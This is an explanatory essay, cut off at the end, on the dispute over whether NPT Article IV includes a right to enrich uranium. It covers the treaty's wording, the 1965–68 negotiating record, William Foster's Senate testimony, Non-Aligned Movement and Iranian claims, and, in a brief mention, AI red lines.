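# Does the Non-Proliferation Treaty give states a right to enrich uranium? The unsettled dispute over Article IV and what it implies for AI red lines

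## What does Article IV say, and why does enrichment matter?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in 1968, entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. Article IV refers to an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. It does not mention uranium enrichment, the process that makes fuel for most power reactors and, if carried further, the explosive material for a bomb. Iran and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing states that negotiates as a bloc at NPT meetings, read the right as covering enrichment and the rest of the fuel cycle (the inclusive reading). Several Western states, including the United States, hold that Article IV gives no right to enrich, or gives one only under demanding conditions (the restrictive reading). No court,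 agency or conference of the parties has decided which reading is correct.

Iran has been the hardest case. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, President Donald Trump named preventing an Iranian nuclear weapon as a main objective, according to WTOP's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran’s nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026). The dispute also matters for proposed AI red lines, which are international prohibitions on specified AI behaviours, uses or levels of capability. It matters because these prohibitions would have to coexist with a claimed right to develop AI.

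### Two classes of party

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States meet this definition, and every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state. Because the date is fixed, a state cannot become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty by building and testing a bomb later.

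Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, and not to assist, encourage or induce a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or obtain nuclear weapons or any other nuclear explosive device, and not to seek or accept help in making one. Article II prohibits explosive devices but does not list forbidden materials or machines, and the treaty does not define when preparation becomes manufacture.

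Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, the inspection and accounting system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists three objectives for inspectors in these states: to detect the diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Diversion includes removing material from peaceful activities "for purposes unknown", so a state that cannot account for its uranium has a problem even if nobody has found a bomb project. The agency aims for credible assurance rather than certainty, and for deterrence through the risk of early detection. The nuclear-weapon states have no corresponding duty under Article III, but they have made voluntary-offer agreements, under which the agency picks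 facilities to inspect from a list the state provides.

Article III also limits nuclear exports. Paragraph 2 bars all parties from exporting nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for producing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material. Paragraph 3 requires safeguards to comply with Article IV and to avoid hampering economic or technological development. Both the export rule and the safeguards duty refer to "special fissionable material", which the IAEA's Statute defines to include enriched uranium. This term is the closest the NPT comes to mentioning enrichment. The treaty regulates the production of enriched uranium but neither bans it nor names it as a right.

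### The words of Article IV

Paragraph 1 is a single sentence that begins "Nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting" the right in question. Lawyers call this a savings clause. Suppose a lease says that nothing in it affects the tenant's right to use the shared garden. To find out whether she may hold a party there, the tenant has to check the building's rules or general property law, because the lease only preserves whatever right she already has. Article VII of the NPT has the same form, since it says that nothing in the treaty affects the right of groups of states to set up regional zones free of nuclear weapons.

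Mark Goodman worked on every NPT review cycle from 1995 until he retired from the US State Department. In *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, Goodman (2026) writes that the treaty recognises the right to use nuclear energy peacefully rather than granting it, as part of the broader sovereign right of states to use natural resources for their own interests. If so, a state's freedom to enrich does not depend on finding the word "enrichment" in Article IV. But Article IV only prevents the NPT itself from being read as limiting the right, and does not protect it from limits imposed elsewhere. Belyea (2013), in *Stalled Iran Nuclear Talks Highlight Divergent Interpretation of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation*, notes that the United States could rely on this gap, since obligations under the United Nations Charter prevail over those in other treaties.

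An "inalienable right" is ordinarily one that its holder cannot sell or surrender, but Article IV attaches conditions to it in the same sentence. "All the Parties", in both classes, have the right to "develop research, production and use of nuclear energy". The textual dispute is mainly about how much the word "production" covers. Iran, as Belyea describes its position, takes the phrase to include making fuel and therefore enriching uranium. American officials have answered that the article mentions no right to enrich, and that a state can exercise the right it does mention without enriching. Both readings are plausible because the sentence protects the production of *energy*, and a reader can treat fuel-making either as part of that or as a separate industry upstream of it.

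The treaty does not define "peaceful purposes" either, as Jonas and Braunstein (2018) observe in *What's Intent Got to Do with It*. A plant's purpose depends on the intentions of the people who run it, and these cannot be determined from machinery that has more than one use. A submarine reactor is military equipment, but Article II does not forbid it because it is not an explosive device. The IAEA's standard agreements let a state arrange with the agency to take nuclear material out of safeguards while it serves a permitted military use such as naval propulsion. Jonas and Braunstein nevertheless conclude that naval reactor fuel is not a peaceful purpose. If they are right, some nuclear activities fall outside both the prohibition in Article II and the protection in Article IV.

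The phrase "without discrimination" in Article IV is odd because the treaty treats nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states differently. It cannot cancel the inequality in Articles I to III, so it must apply to peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Jonas and Braunstein record the complaint of "nuclear apartheid", that the nuclear-weapon states withhold certain materials and technologies to preserve their rank. The phrase also bears on how non-nuclear-weapon states are treated relative to each other. World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* lists working plants in four of them, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil, so anyone who would deny the technology to another needs a reason other than its status as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

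The last condition, "in conformity with Articles I and II", is one possible ground for denying a state the right, since a state that is trying to build a bomb cannot claim the protection of Article IV. Belyea suggests that American negotiators could argue that Iran had lost its claim in this way. Goodman treats the right as subject to Article III's monitoring as well. States are bound by that monitoring duty, but paragraph 1 names only Articles I and II, so it is open to argument whether a state that breaches safeguards loses the right when there is no proof of a weapons purpose.

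Under paragraph 2, all parties promise to help bring about the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses, and each has a right to take part in it. Parties in a position to do so must also cooperate in developing peaceful applications further, especially in non-nuclear-weapon states and with consideration for the needs of developing areas. Goodman stresses that these are obligations, not just recognition of a right. They are loose, however, because the paragraph names no technology and doesn't specify who judges what is possible.

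### How one plant can serve two purposes

Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and only 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. The two are chemically nearly identical, so a plant has to separate them by their slight difference in mass. Operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into centrifuges whose rotors turn at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules drift outward, and the gas near the axis becomes very slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each centrifuge enriches the gas so little, engineers connect hundreds or thousands in chains called cascades, each passing its enriched gas to the next.

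The physicist John Holdren works through the arithmetic of enrichment in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*. Most power reactors today use uranium enriched to around 5%. An explosive becomes theoretically possible at 20%, though the mass required makes it hardly practical. The IAEA uses the same 20% threshold to separate low from high enriched uranium. Weapon designers want more than 90%, and Holdren treats 93% as ideal.

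Enriching natural uranium to the 5% used in reactor fuel takes most of the work needed to reach the 93% used in bombs. Engineers measure this work in separative work units, which express how much sorting of heavy from light atoms a task requires. On Holdren's figures, making one kilogram of 93% uranium from natural uranium takes about 202 units. About 144 of those, or 71%, go into making the 19.7 kilograms of 5% fuel needed for that kilogram. Enriching the fuel from 5% to 93% takes about another 58.

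Most of the uranium-238 that must be removed to make weapons-grade uranium is gone by the time enrichment reaches 5%. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. Ignoring the losses of a real plant, reaching 5% means discarding about 860 atoms of uranium-238. Going from 5% to 20% means discarding about 105 more, from 20% to 60% about 23, and from 60% to 90% about four. Atoms discarded are not the same measure as separative work, but separative work follows a similar pattern because each later stage handles much less material. According to the World Nuclear Association, one tonne of natural uranium could yield 120 to 130 kilograms of power-reactor fuel, 26 kilograms of typical research-reactor fuel or 5.6 kilograms of weapons-grade material.

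Other published estimates cover the intermediate enrichment levels. Iran Watch's *Iran Moves Closer to a Bomb* puts the share of the work already done at 70% for fuel enriched to 3.5% and 90% for uranium enriched to 19.75%. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021) and Foreign Policy's *The 20 Percent Solution* also give 90% for uranium enriched to 20%. For 60%, the highest level Iran had reached, Holdren calculates 97%, and Goldston (2026), in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, puts it at 99%.

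| Share of uranium-235 | Typical use | Work toward weapon grade already done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium, usable in a few reactor types | None |
| 3.5–5% | Fuel for most power reactors | About 70% |
| 20% | Research reactors; start of "high enriched" uranium | About 90% |
| 60% | Highest level Iran had reached | 97–99% |
| 90% and above | Weapons; some research and medical uses | All |

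The figures in the fourth row differ slightly because Holdren and Goldston make different assumptions. Holdren assumes enrichment to 93% and Goldston to 90%. Goldston's totals are also consistent with a plant that leaves far more uranium-235 in its waste, which takes less effort but yields less product. The argument over Article IV doesn't depend on which figure is better.

The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. A large power reactor needs about 20,000 kilograms of 5% fuel a year, which Holdren estimates would occupy some 2,900 modern centrifuges. The same capacity could enrich the uranium for roughly 15 bombs a year of the simplest design, which uses about 50 kilograms each, or about twice as many of a more efficient design. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, says weapons uranium would have to come from plants specially designed for 90% enrichment. The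 Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says a country that has mastered the technology can reconfigure its centrifuges for either product. These statements are compatible, because a cascade laid out for reactor fuel is not laid out for bomb material, but changing the layout takes far less work than building an enrichment industry. Inspectors can measure the level of enrichment on the day they visit, but not what a government intends to do with the same centrifuges in five years.

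Reprocessing raises the same difficulty with plutonium. Inside a reactor, some uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium-239. A reprocessing plant dissolves the used fuel and chemically separates the plutonium, which can go into new fuel or a weapon. The IAEA's working figure for a first-generation bomb is eight kilograms of plutonium, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Holdren considers reprocessing more demanding and dangerous than enrichment, and harder to hide.

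A country can use nuclear energy without doing either. Some reactors, such as the Canadian CANDU design, run on natural uranium, and most countries with other types buy their enriched fuel. Goodman counts 31 countries with nuclear power, while the World Nuclear Association names only four large commercial enrichers: Orano, Rosatom, Urenco and China's CNNC. Whether a right to nuclear energy includes a right to make one's own fuel is therefore an open question, and the answer affects who controls the supply.

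### Liberties and claims

Part of the dispute over Article IV arises because people use the word "right" for more than one legal relation and switch between them. One is a liberty, which means that the holder breaks no duty by doing something. Anyone is at liberty to sit on an empty park bench, but nobody has to keep it free for them, so they have no complaint if they arrive to find it full. A claim is stronger, because it corresponds to somebody else's duty to help or not to interfere. A train passenger with a reserved seat has a claim, since the railway must provide the seat and the other passengers must leave it alone.

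Paragraph 1 of Article IV reads most naturally as preserving a liberty. It rules out reading the NPT as a ban on peaceful nuclear work, but it places no express duty on other states. Paragraph 2 does impose duties and so contains a claim, although the claim is to an "exchange" whose extent the text leaves vague. Goodman similarly argues that the NPT generally permits enrichment and reprocessing that do not serve weapons, but that Article IV gives no right of access to any particular technology and does not oblige its holders to supply it.

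The distinction changes what each side has to prove. Iran maintains, as Goodman reports, that sanctions over its programme and attacks on its facilities violate its rights under the NPT. A bare liberty to enrich would not support that complaint. Iran would have to show that other states have a duty not to interfere, whether under Article IV or under other law such as the UN Charter's rules on the use of force. Belyea quotes the American position that the United States "does not believe there is an inherent right to enrichment". If that means the NPT forbids peaceful enrichment under safeguards, the text offers little support for it. If it means that other states have no duty to assist or tolerate an enrichment programme, it is much easier to defend, and it is compatible with a liberty to enrich. The two governments may therefore disagree less than they think about what the treaty permits.

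### The rules for reading a treaty

Articles 31 and 32 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) set out the agreed rules for interpreting treaties. Article 31 requires interpreters to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their "ordinary meaning" in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the rest of the text, the preamble, and any agreement that all the parties made in connection with concluding the treaty. Interpreters must also take account of later agreements between the parties about the treaty's meaning, later practice that "establishes the agreement of the parties", and other relevant rules of international law. Practice by some parties over the objection of others does not qualify. A term has a special meaning only if the parties intended one.

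Article 32 allows interpreters to use supplementary evidence, especially the record of the negotiations (the "preparatory work"). They may use it to confirm a meaning already reached under Article 31. They may use it to determine the meaning only where interpretation under Article 31 leaves the text "ambiguous or obscure" or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

The rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties apply to the NPT as customary law, even though the NPT is older than the Convention. The NPT is dated 1 July 1968, while the Convention followed in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980. The Convention's Article 4 limits it to treaties that states conclude after it binds them, but makes an exception for rules that would apply to a treaty independently of the Convention. The International Trade Centre, in *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*,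 describes the Convention as a codification of customary law that was already established and binding. The governments that negotiated the NPT were also already familiar with the rules. The General Assembly had decided in December 1966 to convene the conference on the law of treaties, as the United Nations (2008) recounts, and the conference's first session closed in Vienna on 24 May 1968, just over five weeks before the NPT opened for signature.

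Both sides can use the rules of interpretation to support their reading of Article IV. The NPT's preamble affirms that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all parties, which favours a broad right. It also expresses the belief that the spread of nuclear weapons would seriously increase the danger of nuclear war, which favours caution about the technology that makes their explosive material. Because "production" has two ordinary readings and the treaty's purposes support different conclusions, Article IV(1) is arguably "ambiguous or obscure", which makes the negotiating record worth consulting.

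## What did the negotiators decide about enrichment?

The negotiators made no specific decision about enrichment. They left the word out of the treaty and rejected several proposals that came close to the subject. Most of the amendments they debated concerned who would supply nuclear materials and know-how, not who would be allowed to make fuel. They negotiated mainly in Geneva between 1965 and 1968, in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament (ENDC), where the United States and the Soviet Union were co-chairs and wrote the drafts. The standard account is *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980). Shaker was in the Egyptian delegation in Geneva during those years, so he writes partly as a participant.

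### What the non-nuclear states feared to lose

Neither the American nor the Soviet draft of 1965 had an article on peaceful nuclear energy. Pressure to add one grew after August 1966, when the United States raised the question of peaceful nuclear explosions, meaning the use of nuclear charges for jobs such as excavation. The American plan reserved these explosions for the nuclear-weapon states, and other governments began to worry about what else the treaty would reserve for those states.

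According to Shaker, they feared that controls on their civilian programmes would cut them off from nuclear knowledge, and that inspections might be used for industrial espionage. They also feared depending on the nuclear-weapon states, which would remain the main sellers of reactor fuel and equipment. Willy Brandt, then West Germany's foreign minister, told parliament on 27 April 1967 that his country would accept nothing that hindered peaceful use, because its future as a modern industrial state depended on it.

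The worry about fuel was well founded. Only the five nuclear-weapon states produced enriched uranium at the time, and they kept the methods secret. Shaker cites estimates that the three American plants could deliver 17.1 million separative work units a year, more than forty times the capacity of the British plant. Italy had already built reactors of American design and had few sources of fuel besides the United States. This probably explains why most of the amendments were requests for help from other states, since a liberty to enrich was of little immediate use to a country without the technology.

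### How Article IV grew

The first text of Article IV appeared in the identical drafts that the co-chairs submitted on 24 August 1967. It was a single paragraph that began with the "inalienable right" and then added a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange of information". The American delegate acknowledged that the idea came from the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the 1967 agreement on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Latin America. Mexico had suggested wording for such an article in March.

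The drafters never changed the language of the inalienable right after that. On 18 January 1968 they gave it its own paragraph, as Mexico had asked, and all later additions went into paragraph 2. The January draft widened the exchange to "scientific and technological information" and required parties in a position to do so to "co-operate in contributing" to peaceful applications elsewhere. Five days later, Britain's delegate told the committee that the changes in the new draft came very largely from the committee's own proposals, according to the minutes in ENDC (1968).

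A joint draft of 11 March did not change Article IV. The last changes came in New York, where the General Assembly's First Committee debated the treaty that spring. The text of 31 May added a duty to "facilitate" the exchange and expanded the exchange to include equipment and materials. After Chile intervened, it also added the phrase about the needs of developing areas. Shaker reprints seven texts in his appendices, from the American draft of August 1965 to the one the Assembly commended in June 1968.

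The co-chairs' first version of the article therefore included "production", the word at the centre of today's dispute. Shaker reports no amendment that would have defined the word.

### The proposals for wider rights

Shaker gives the dates, and in most cases the wording, of the proposals that non-nuclear states made on peaceful uses.

| Date | State | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 1967 | Italy | Nuclear-weapon states to transfer set amounts of fissionable material to other states for peaceful use | The committee never seriously examined it |
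| 19 September 1967 | Mexico | A "duty to contribute" to "production, industries, and other applications" of nuclear energy | The co-chairs took part of it, in weaker words |
| 19 October 1967 | Romania | "On a basis of equality", before "without discrimination" | Romania did not pursue it |
| 31 October 1967 and 13 February 1968 | Brazil | A right for all parties to develop nuclear explosives for civil use | The co-chairs refused |
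| 2 November 1967 | Nigeria | Every party to co-operate directly or through the IAEA, and to report on it each year | The co-chairs refused; Nigeria dropped the reports in March 1968 |
| 20 February 1968 | Italy | An "inalienable right" to acquire fissionable materials and equipment | "Equipment" and "materials" entered paragraph 2 |
| 28 February 1968 | Nigeria | "Undertake to facilitate", in place of a right to participate | Both phrases entered the final text |

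Mexico's proposal was the broadest on industry. Canada objected that the word "duty" might oblige suppliers to meet every request, and Britain objected that some countries would expect to receive for nothing what others had worked hard to produce. The January draft therefore referred to co-operating in contributing to "applications", and the words "production, industries" were dropped from the duty to help other states. The right in paragraph 1 kept the word "production" throughout.

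Italy's amendment came closest to addressing the fuel cycle. According to the minutes in ENDC (1968), it would have protected a right to acquire "source and special fissionable materials", and equipment for using them, for peaceful purposes. Enriched uranium is a special fissionable material, so the amendment would have protected a right to buy enriched fuel, though not explicitly a right to make it. The United States at first thought the addition unnecessary because, in its view, the clause on co-operation already covered the supply of nuclear materials. Canada had likewise called Romania's amendment redundant. Such objections are poor evidence against the proposer's reading, because a state that calls an amendment redundant may agree with its substance.

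The co-chairs partly accommodated Italy in paragraph 2. The General Assembly went further in the resolution that commended the treaty. Its preamble noted that signatories would be able to acquire fissionable materials, as well as "equipment for the processing, use and production of nuclear material for peaceful purposes". That description naturally covers enrichment equipment, and the passage is probably the best evidence in the drafting history for the inclusive reading. But it appears in an Assembly recommendation, not in the treaty, and "will be able to acquire" is weaker than the "right" to research, production and use in the same preambular paragraph.

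Goodman writes that several countries proposed amendments spelling out rights to fuel-cycle technology and obligations to supply fuel, and that the negotiators did not adopt them. He cites Shaker's pages on Article IV, which support the claim about fuel supply better than the claim about technology. None of the amendments Shaker quotes mentions enrichment, reprocessing or the fuel cycle. Italy's amendment ended in a compromise. Goodman may also have relied on other papers, such as a memorandum Spain submitted in early 1968, which the U.S. Department of State history of the negotiations lists among the responses to the January draft.

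Even if a state had asked for a right to enrich and the co-chairs had refused, that would not mean enrichment was prohibited. A town council that votes down a motion to guarantee every resident a market stall has not outlawed trading. Non-nuclear-weapon states do lack the right that Brazil's amendment sought, but that is because Article II expressly forbids them "other nuclear explosive devices", and the refusal of the amendment only confirms this. No article of the NPT expressly forbids enrichment.

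### The proposals for wider prohibitions

Some early drafts covered earlier stages of making a bomb than the final treaty does. The Soviet draft of 24 September 1965 prohibited preparation for the manufacture of nuclear weapons as well as manufacture itself. The American text of March 1966, which New Left Review's *Aims, Limitations and Achievements* reproduces in part, barred nuclear-weapon states from assisting "in the preparation for such manufacture". This language was gone by August 1967. If it had survived, a government could have argued that an enrichment plant was a form of preparation.

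On 24 February 1966, the Swedish delegate Alva Myrdal compared manufacture to a long ladder and asked on which rung the treaty should place its barrier. (Shaker's footnote gives the year as 1968, but the meeting number shows it was 1966.) In her view, banning only the final act "would seem to come late", while investigating politicians' preliminary thinking or scientists' laboratory research would be difficult and intrusive. She wondered whether the negotiators could find "a middle link". Enrichment would have been an obvious candidate, but the final text specifies no such step and just says "manufacture".

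Another group of proposals concerned the nuclear-weapon states' own production. In May 1966, India suggested that the treaty's first article should prohibit anyone from producing nuclear weapons. In response to the American and Soviet draft, Burma's delegate, U Maung Maung, asked for an article committing the nuclear-weapon states to definite steps, including a cut-off of "all production of fissile materials for weapon purposes" and the diversion of such material to peaceful use. The United States and the Soviet Union replied to such demands that concrete disarmament measures would prevent agreement on the treaty and had to wait until afterwards. The non-aligned states got Article VI, a general promise to negotiate in good faith.

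The rejection of Burma's proposal has very little bearing on civilian enrichment. The proposal would have stopped the existing nuclear powers from making material for weapons, and it would not have covered a plant making reactor fuel under inspection. The deletion of "preparation" is more relevant, since it narrowed what Article II forbids. Shaker infers that non-nuclear-weapon states may receive help with activities that fall short of manufacture. But that widens a state's liberty without giving it a claim, because narrowing a ban does not oblige anyone to provide what the ban no longer covers.

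Switzerland, which was not a member of the committee, tried to clarify whether the treaty allowed enrichment. In an aide-memoire to the co-chairs dated 17 November 1967, it said it understood that the ban on manufacture did not cover "enrichment of uranium, extraction of plutonium from nuclear fuels" and several other fuel-cycle steps, provided the purpose was civil. It added that the co-chairs could confirm this. The closest thing to a confirmation that Shaker quotes came in Washington the following summer.

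### What William Foster told the Senate

William Foster directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and had represented the United States in the co-chairs' private meetings. In July 1968, after the treaty had opened for signature, he answered senators' questions about what Article II prohibits. He said that a comprehensive definition of "manufacture" was not possible at that time, and he offered a test based on purpose. Facts indicating that the purpose of an activity was to acquire a nuclear explosive "would tend to show non-compliance". Building an experimental prototype of a nuclear explosive would count as manufacture, and so would producing components that could be used only in one.

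Foster then gave examples of activities that the United States would not consider violations in themselves. He said that neither enriching uranium nor stockpiling fissionable material for a peaceful programme would violate Article II "so long as these activities were safeguarded under Article III". He said the same of plutonium-fuelled reactors and research on metallic plutonium, the form used in bomb cores.

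James Acton remarks in *What Does Article IV Mean?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2008) that he had never seen the passage on enrichment before, because writers usually quote only the purpose test. Foster mentioned no maximum level of enrichment or stockpile size, but the passage covers only safeguarded activities in a peaceful programme. He had just said that placing an activity under safeguards would help to allay suspicion but would not "in and of itself" settle whether it complied. His testimony therefore does not support a government that enriches in secret, or one that enriches under inspection while designing a warhead elsewhere.

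Acton takes Foster to mean that Article IV permits almost anything short of building a weapon, if it is safeguarded and peaceful in intent. That goes a little beyond what Foster said. He was explaining what Article II forbids, and in that testimony he did not mention a duty on other states to supply enrichment technology. American officials denied any such duty when they discussed Article IV directly. The US Atomic Energy Commission stated for the 1969 Senate hearings that the article did not oblige the United States to "meet all requests and demands" and did not override American nuclear law.

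Goodman says that the United States gave other governments the same assurance on enrichment during the negotiations. A statement to other negotiators would be better evidence of a shared understanding than one to senators, but the page of Shaker that Goodman cites reports only the Senate testimony. American diplomats are unlikely to have told their counterparts anything different, but the page does not establish that they gave them the same assurance.

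### Was the silence deliberate?

Jonas and Braunstein argue that the drafters knew about enrichment and reprocessing and deliberately left them out of Article IV. They say the nuclear-weapon states were unwilling to recognise a right to the whole fuel cycle, so they and the non-nuclear-weapon states settled for language vague enough for each side to present at home as a victory.

The drafters almost certainly knew about enrichment, since the Swiss had named it in writing. The safeguards article also shows that the co-chairs had thought about weapon-usable material. According to the U.S. Department of State history, Foster reminded the Soviet delegation on 26 August 1967 that it was the materials that could be used to make bombs. The Soviet compromise text of 1 September applied safeguards to special fissionable material whether a state was producing, processing or using it, and it provided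 for international trade in equipment for all three. The two delegations were planning to inspect production of this material in non-nuclear states. This doesn't prove that they had enrichment plants in mind, because plutonium from reactors is also special fissionable material.

The claim that negotiators struck a bargain over vague wording is harder to confirm. Shaker's account of paragraph 1 mentions no one asking for enrichment or being talked out of it. The co-chairs supplied the language in August 1967 and it stayed. The drafters may simply have seen no need to list enrichment among the things states could do. According to New Left Review, governments interpreted the arms-control treaties of that generation on the premise that a treaty "deals with what is prohibited, not with what is permitted". Article IV fits that premise awkwardly because it does address what states may do, but a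 savings clause doesn't have to list the rights it preserves.

The treaty's silence on enrichment therefore seems deliberate, in that informed negotiators chose general words and kept them. The evidence does not show whether they meant those words to include enrichment or exclude it.

Some governments were soon dissatisfied with the result. At a conference of non-nuclear-weapon states in Geneva in September 1968, West Germany's delegate complained that the wording did not distinguish clearly enough between peaceful uses and the prohibited production of weapons. Switzerland asked for "effective access" to secret nuclear technology, particularly enrichment. The conference adopted a much milder request, inviting the nuclear-weapon states to tell the IAEA from time to time whether they could declassify anything. Switzerland did name enrichment in its demand and failed to get what it wanted. But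 it was asking for other countries' secrets, more than two months after the treaty opened for signature, so its demand was not a rejected amendment to Article IV.

### What the drafting history can prove

An interpreter who finds Article IV ambiguous may turn to the preparatory work under Article 32 of the Vienna Convention, but she needs to find evidence of a common understanding there. Rejected amendments rarely provide it, because governments oppose a proposal when it costs too much, when it is badly worded or when they think the text already covers the point. All three motives appear in the record of 1967 and 1968. The Swiss aide-memoire is more specific, but it gives one government's view, and its value depends on whether the co-chairs and the other parties accepted it.

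Foster testified to his own legislature after the text was final, so his testimony is not preparatory work in the strict sense. Interpreters may still consider it, because Article 32 does not limit them to preparatory work. Goodman regards American statements on this matter as authoritative, since the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the treaty together and jointly decided how to answer amendments. That is a reason to take Foster seriously, but the other parties agreed to the treaty's words, not his explanation of them. Josef Goldblat, an arms-control scholar cited by Arms Control Wonk, says nobody has challenged Foster's criteria, which also gives them some weight. But Acton thinks that one extra paragraph of Senate testimony hardly settles the issue.

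Foster's testimony makes it difficult to maintain that the United States understood Article II in 1968 as a ban on safeguarded enrichment. An American official could have made the treaty look tougher by telling senators that it stopped other countries from enriching uranium, but Foster told them the opposite. His testimony doesn't help much with the separate question of whether other states must tolerate an enrichment programme they distrust.

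The confidential American files, often marked "secret", record what the co-chairs said to each other and what Washington told its NATO allies. They can show why a phrase is in the treaty, but a government outside those conversations could not have agreed to an understanding it had no way of knowing about.

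## What is the case that the right includes enrichment?

Defenders of the inclusive reading argue from the wording of Article IV and from the freedom states have under general international law, so they don't need to prove that the negotiators had enrichment in mind. Daniel Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, gives a detailed version of the argument in *Fundamental State Rights* (Singh, Joyner and Roscini, 2016), a journal issue he co-edited.

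The argument starts with the words "research, production and use" in Article IV. The article does not specify which methods of production it covers, so excluding enrichment means reading an exception into it. Joyner reports that Iranian officials go further and say the right would be nearly worthless without enrichment. That is an exaggeration, since most countries with nuclear power buy their fuel, though they depend on sellers remaining willing to supply them.

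The next step in the argument is the principle that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. Lawyers call this the Lotus principle, after a 1927 judgment. In a debate hosted by Carnegie, Joyner applied it to Article IV and concluded that only Articles I and II limit the right. Neither mentions enrichment. On this view, the fate of the amendments proposed in 1967 and 1968 matters little, because states would be free to enrich without them.

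No general rule stopped a state from enriching uranium before the treaty was signed in 1968, and the savings clause in Article IV preserves whatever right existed then. Joyner, like Goodman, connects that right with states' sovereignty over their natural resources, since some would enrich uranium from their own mines.

The drafters prescribed inspection to address the danger of misuse. The Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) relies on this in its working paper *The inalienable right to develop research, production and uses of nuclear energy* (2019), where it argues that the treaty prohibits no peaceful technology on the ground of its "sensitivity" and requires only full IAEA safeguards. This is the weakest part of the case, because Article III establishes what inspection a state must accept, but not that inspection makes every activity acceptable. William Foster told the Senate in 1968 that safeguards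 alone would not settle whether an activity complied with the treaty. The rest of the argument supports a liberty to enrich for peaceful purposes under inspection, which Goodman also accepts.

### What NAM and Iran claim

The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the NPT (2026) claimed for each state a "sovereign right to develop the full national fuel cycle for peaceful purposes" in a statement that Indonesia's delegate delivered at the review conference in New York on 4 May 2026. The statement does not use the word "enrichment", but a full fuel cycle includes it. The group also insisted that any decision about multilateral approaches to the fuel cycle, such as shared enrichment plants, be made by consensus, which would let a single state block it.

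NAM held this position before the war with Iran. In a working paper for the 2015 review conference, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the NPT claimed that each party has a sovereign right to define its "national energy and fuel-cycle policies".

Iran's *The inalienable right to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy* (2024), a working paper with almost the same title as NAM's, extends the right to "all areas of nuclear activities and technology", explicitly including enrichment and reprocessing. It cites NAM's papers and the final documents of three review conferences that called for respect for each country's fuel-cycle policies.

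Iran pressed the claim harder after the war began. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* counts five working papers that Iran submitted to the 2026 conference after the outbreak. In one, dated 19 March, Iran called for states to uphold the right "without any condition or discrimination", according to Pandey (2026) in *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy' Dilemma?*. In the general debate on 29 April, Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Najafi (2026), accused the United States of trying to force Iran to abandon an "inherent right" to a full fuel cycle.

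In May, Britain and Iran disagreed in the committee on peaceful uses about whether the right is conditional. According to the machine-generated United Nations (2026) transcript, Britain's delegate said that the right depends on conformity with Articles I and II and therefore gives no automatic entitlement to enrichment. Iran's delegate replied at the end of the meeting that the treaty sets no "numerical ceiling on uranium enrichment", that enrichment to 60% is "not in and of itself prohibited", and that the right "is not subject to any conditions".

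He was correct that the NPT sets no ceiling, since none of its articles mentions a level of enrichment. But the lack of a ceiling does not make every level peaceful. Foster's test is whether the facts point to a weapons purpose, and a large stock of uranium enriched to 60% is one such fact if its owner has no civilian use for it. The United Nations' *(Main Committee II) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026) records that the European Union told another committee that Iran's highly enriched uranium had "no credible civilian justification". Iran can answer that by describing a civilian use, but not by pointing out that the treaty sets no limit.

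The claim that the right has no conditions is harder to defend. The Iranian delegate quoted Article IV up to "without discrimination" but omitted the condition that follows, "in conformity with Articles I and II". *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (2026), from Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, and the 2024 working paper leave out the same words. NAM quoted the whole phrase near the start of its 4 May statement, and its 2019 paper also ties each state's fuel-cycle policy to its "rights and obligations under the Treaty".

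Some NAM members are less careful than others about the conditions in Article IV. The Arab Group, which aligned itself with NAM's statement, told the conference that the article "leaves no room for reinterpretation or conditions". It was objecting to exporters who add conditions beyond those in the treaty, and Iran may be making the same objection. Iran always describes the right as one to *peaceful* nuclear energy, which is already a condition. Its mission in Vienna asked the conference to declare that "possible concerns" about proliferation shall not restrict the right in any way, and in its 2024 paper it objected to limits based on "allegations of non-compliance". On this reading, Iran's position is that suspicion alone cannot take away a treaty right. That is a reasonable view, and it is compatible with Article IV's requirement that nuclear activities conform with Articles I and II.

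### How far China and Russia go

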